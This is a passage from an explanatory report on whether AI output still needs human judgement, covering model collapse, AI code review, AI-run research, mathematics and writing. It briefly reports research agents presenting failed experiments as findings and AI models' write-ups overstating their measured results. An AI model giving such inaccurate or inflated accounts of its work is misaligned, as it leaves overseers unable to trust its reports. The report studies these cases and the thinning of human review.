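Their method first trains a system on a reward that a person has written. It then collects preferences between that system's behaviour and that of a safer reference system. From these it learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for actions that had earned too much. The method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But the researchers generated the preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of asking people, so the test didn't include the systematic mistakes that real annotators make.

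### Training on a model's own output

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, and DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 examples of reasoning that an earlier version had written. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed how repeated training on model output can go wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

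Model collapse begins when rare material disappears from the training data. Suppose 1% of texts mention a certain disease, and each text a model writes has the same 1% chance of mentioning it. If the model writes 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A new model trained only on those texts would then learn nothing about it, and neither would later models trained on that model's output. Each generation also adds its own errors to the data. When researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated much less.

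Later studies found that collapse depends on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new output to everything collected so far. In a simple statistical model, the error after $n$ generations is proportional to

$$n \;\text{ with replacement}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\text{ with accumulation}$$

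After 100 generations, replacing the old data multiplies the original error by 100. If new data is added to the old instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast. Adding data is also closer to what happens on the internet, where old human text remains available.

Filtering out bad examples also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that a model can then learn from generated data without collapsing, even if the filter makes mistakes. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions among its 600,000 examples, and AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had verified. Shumailov and colleagues' result therefore applies to unfiltered output and doesn't show that models need a constant supply of new human writing.

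But filtering answers for correctness doesn't preserve their variety. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. When both versions had hundreds of attempts, the original models solved more problems, which suggests that training made some useful approaches rarer. One correct method may be enough for a mathematics problem, but a model that writes stories could lose most of its range in the same way. A developer who wants to prevent that has to decide which differences between stories are worth keeping.

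## Do the things AI produces still need people to judge their worth?

Some of them do, because some things are valuable only if people value them. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid. AI models are getting better at predicting what people will like, but those predictions are right only if people do like the result. Whether people still need to judge AI's work matters more now that AI produces software, research papers, proofs and prose faster than people can examine them.

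### Predicting a judgement and making one

Suppose a reader is choosing between new novels. From the blurbs, she can tell whether she will enjoy a novel 70% of the time, while an AI model that knows what she has read before is right 90% of the time. She would be sensible to take the model's advice, but her own verdict is still the standard for judging it. The 90% is the share of novels on which the model's prediction matched her verdict after reading, so if she dislikes a novel it recommended, the model was wrong.

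Some qualities of a book don't depend on what a reader thinks of it. She may be wrong about whether a historical novel gets its dates right, and a model could take over that kind of judgement completely. A model could also do most of the forecasting of what readers enjoy, so that a publisher needed to ask far fewer of them. But it can't replace readers as the people whose enjoyment the publisher is trying to forecast.

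Some judgements are also decisions that only certain people have the right to make. For example, the law gives a planning committee the power to approve a building even if most residents dislike it. Even if an AI could predict the committee's vote perfectly, the building would still need the committee's approval.

### Software: more code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured in completed pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for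 AI-written work.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

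People examined at least as much code in total as before. If these shares apply to the growth since early 2025, there were 310 later pull requests for every 100 earlier ones. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The visible faults didn't increase. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the view that a person has to read every change, but it is limited. These measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and the company may have put its AI label on safer changes.

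The decline in human review isn't universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it.

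Human and AI review also overlap. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. A human approval may therefore rest partly on an AI model's summary.

Software can pass review without anybody wanting it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimated how much output rose after developers adopted the full range of AI coding tools, and found that the increase was smaller for kinds of output closer to a finished product.

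| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, shows what that implies for a single stage:

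$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is finished output, $X$ is the code supplied to the stage, $H$ is human effort, and all three start at 1. The exponent −3 corresponds to the elasticity of 0.25. If $H$ stays the same, finished output rises by 24% when $X$ rises to 2.8, and by only 26% with unlimited code. The estimate describes how developers worked between 2022 and 2026, and human effort would matter less if AI took over more of the reviewing.

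Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of these marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the researchers can't tell which. Low use is also an imperfect sign of low worth, since an app that only one family uses may be very useful to that family.

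### Research: when nobody has a score to check

A research paper is harder to judge than an app, because few people can tell whether it answers its question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so could judge the answers, then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

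The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested their ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, dropped them early and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could be useful, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

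AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents had to submit their drafts to a reviewing model, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But its reviews mixed the most serious faults with many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. The reviewing model may be a good judge of research, but Kirgis and colleagues note that a model that rejected everything would have done equally well, because both papers were bad.

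The human graders weren't neutral either, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Human reviewing is also erratic. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The rejections of the AI-written papers are still convincing because the faults were specific and serious. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. But two research questions are too few to show how often AI research fails, and developers have released stronger models since.

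Some research has a result that anyone can measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results, but Epoch AI could check the claims against the measured gains. Kirgis's team had no such measurement, so an expert had to read the papers and judge their worth.

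### Mathematics: a correct proof that nobody understands

A proof checker can settle whether a mathematical result is correct, so disagreement about the result's worth has little to do with errors. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the signatories see the same problem in other sciences and creative professions.

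One practical argument for this view is that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know (Cohn, 2026, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*). An engineer might ask an AI model whether a scheduling program always finds an answer, and get a correct proof that it does. If the program sometimes takes a thousand years, the engineer asked the wrong question, and someone who understood the proof might have noticed the problem.

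People also learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours to get 7, 19, 37 and 61. Repeating this gave 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that the same process turns the $n$th powers into a row of identical numbers, each equal to $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he later met it in class, and a finished proof from an AI model would not have taught him that.

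Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group, which he partly belongs to, that their attitude is wrong.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presents stronger objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that understanding is partly a luxury. He holds that people can build on a machine-made theorem if it is true and useful. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, accepts that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He thinks mathematicians should examine those incentives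 before blaming machines for producing so much.

Nguyen's argument is strong for mathematics as a tool, because an aircraft designer can use a verified theorem without knowing why it is true. It is weaker for mathematics as a human activity. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. If so, AI could still help by writing good explanations, perhaps better ones than mathematicians write, but they would have to be judged by whether people understood them.

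### Writing and art: blind tests and labels

Readers often like AI writing when they don't know AI wrote it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. People identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment with 696 people, the AI poems got higher average ratings. The participants weren't experts, and the researchers suggest they preferred the AI poems partly because those were easier to understand.

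Expert readers are harder to please, but their preference for human writing depends on how developers train the model. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) compared short passages by AI models with passages by writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes, all in the style of prize-winning authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality.

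The second study is good evidence that a model can learn an expert's taste well enough to satisfy it. It tested short imitations of authors whom readers already admired, so it doesn't show that a model can write a good novel in a new style. A good test result also doesn't mean that AI improves what is on sale. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

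People's ratings also depend on who they are told wrote something. Porter and Machery told some participants that a poem was by AI and others that it was by a person. Those who believed it was by AI rated it lower, whether or not that was true.

This penalty may be a prejudice. If a reader calls a poem's rhythm clumsy only after hearing that a machine wrote it, the label has distorted her judgement of the rhythm. But a reader may also want something that the text alone can't provide. For example, a person may treasure a love letter as a sign of what someone felt. If she values it less after learning that a chatbot wrote it, she hasn't misjudged the prose.

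Better writing from a model can't remove that kind of disappointment, although a seller can avoid it by hiding who wrote the text. Blind tests therefore compare the quality of two texts fairly, but they leave out part of what some readers value.

### Why people's judgement might remain necessary

People may not have a preference until they see the options. A couple planning a kitchen may have no opinion about open shelves until a designer shows them some. A model could learn to forecast their reaction, but that reaction may depend on what the model shows them. Suppose the couple choose whichever of two designs they see second. A system that controls the order can predict their choice perfectly, but its accuracy doesn't show that they got the kitchen that was better for them. Research on constructed preferences suggests that they may need time, several alternatives and a chance to change their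 minds to form a preference. This argument is weaker for things people buy often, such as coffee, because their past choices already show what they like.

When there are more options, choosing between them also becomes a larger part of the work. In environmental health, for example, Carter's *Taste and the End of Scarcity* notes that computer models can now produce dozens of scenarios of people's exposure to a hazard in the time it once took to set up one. Someone still has to choose which scenario to use, and for which community. Carter argues that whoever makes these choices needs to be accountable to the people affected, because otherwise a few professionals would impose their own taste on everyone else.

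Some things are valuable because a person made or chose them. People still watch human chess players, even though a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Judgments can also be valuable because they come from a person. A literary prize from a jury of novelists shows that other novelists admire the book, and a model that predicted the jury's vote perfectly couldn't give the author that admiration. A dying patient may likewise want company from someone who can feel sympathy as well as recognise distress.

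These preferences can change, however, and most people will give them up if the alternative is much cheaper or better. Someone who pays 20% more for a hand-made suit may not pay ten times more, and few patients would insist on a human diagnosis if an AI system's were much more accurate. People might even come to prefer some things because a machine made them.

Other decisions seem to require someone who can answer for them. If a court sends a man to prison, he can reasonably expect a judge to give reasons and take responsibility. One argument for this is that human judges make fewer serious mistakes or explain themselves better, but it weakens as AI improves. Another is that only a person has the standing to judge another person. No improvement in AI can refute that, but its supporters have to accept worse decisions if human judges are less accurate than AI.

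Accountability also requires reviewers to check the work they approve. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, while each reviewer's workload doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but if others didn't, the company could blame them for faults they hadn't looked for.

People might also keep judging because of comparative advantage, even if AI judges better. Suppose an AI system can produce either 100 designs or 100 reviews in an hour, and a person can produce either one design or ten reviews. An hour of human reviewing frees six minutes of the AI system's time, enough for ten more designs, whereas the person could have made only one. The person is worse at both tasks but has a comparative advantage in reviewing. This is a reason to use human reviewers only while AI capacity is scarce.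 Even then, the work might not pay enough to live on, since a buyer won't pay a person more for ten reviews than they would cost from the AI system.

### Can AI learn taste?

*Taste Is Not a Moat* argues that taste, the ability to recognise what is good before others do, gives people a real but temporary advantage over AI, though many people in technology expect it to last. A designer's judgement is worth paying for only while it is better than what AI produces by default, which keeps improving.

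The essay describes how someone can pass their taste on to a model. The model shows the person two versions of a headline or a layout and asks which is better and why. After 10 to 15 rounds, it writes a one-page summary of the person's taste, which it can apply to later work. Video platforms learn in a similar way on a much larger scale, from what millions of people watch or skip. The essay relies mainly on its writer's own experience, but Chakrabarty and colleagues' results support its central claim. In their study, a model that learned from an author's books satisfied expert readers.

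In *The Future of Taste*, Drago suggests that some kinds of taste may take longer to learn because feedback comes slowly. A program can grade code in seconds, but the success of a new company may not be clear for years. If each training step took five years, the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would take 52,000 years. A model can avoid most of the wait by studying companies that have already succeeded or failed, but Drago argues that such records may reveal old trends without showing which unlikely idea will work next. He was writing about the models of early 2025, which he found better at criticising essays than at writing them. He was unsure how long that difference would last.

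Both essays treat taste as a skill, and AI can probably learn much of it. A music executive is paid to predict hits, and a model that predicts them better could take over the job. But a song is a hit only if listeners like it, and they need no special skill or pay to do that. The argument that taste decays therefore gives good reason to think AI could replace experts, but little reason to think people's preferences don't count.

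People can also lose much of their influence over a decision while still making the final choice. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 designs for a client, discards 990 and lets her choose from the remaining ten. The system has made almost all the decisions. Looking at a random sample of the discarded designs could show her whether she generally disagrees with the system's choices. But if only a few of the discarded designs were exceptional, a small sample would usually miss them, just as it can miss rare dangerous requests when developers check an AI judge.
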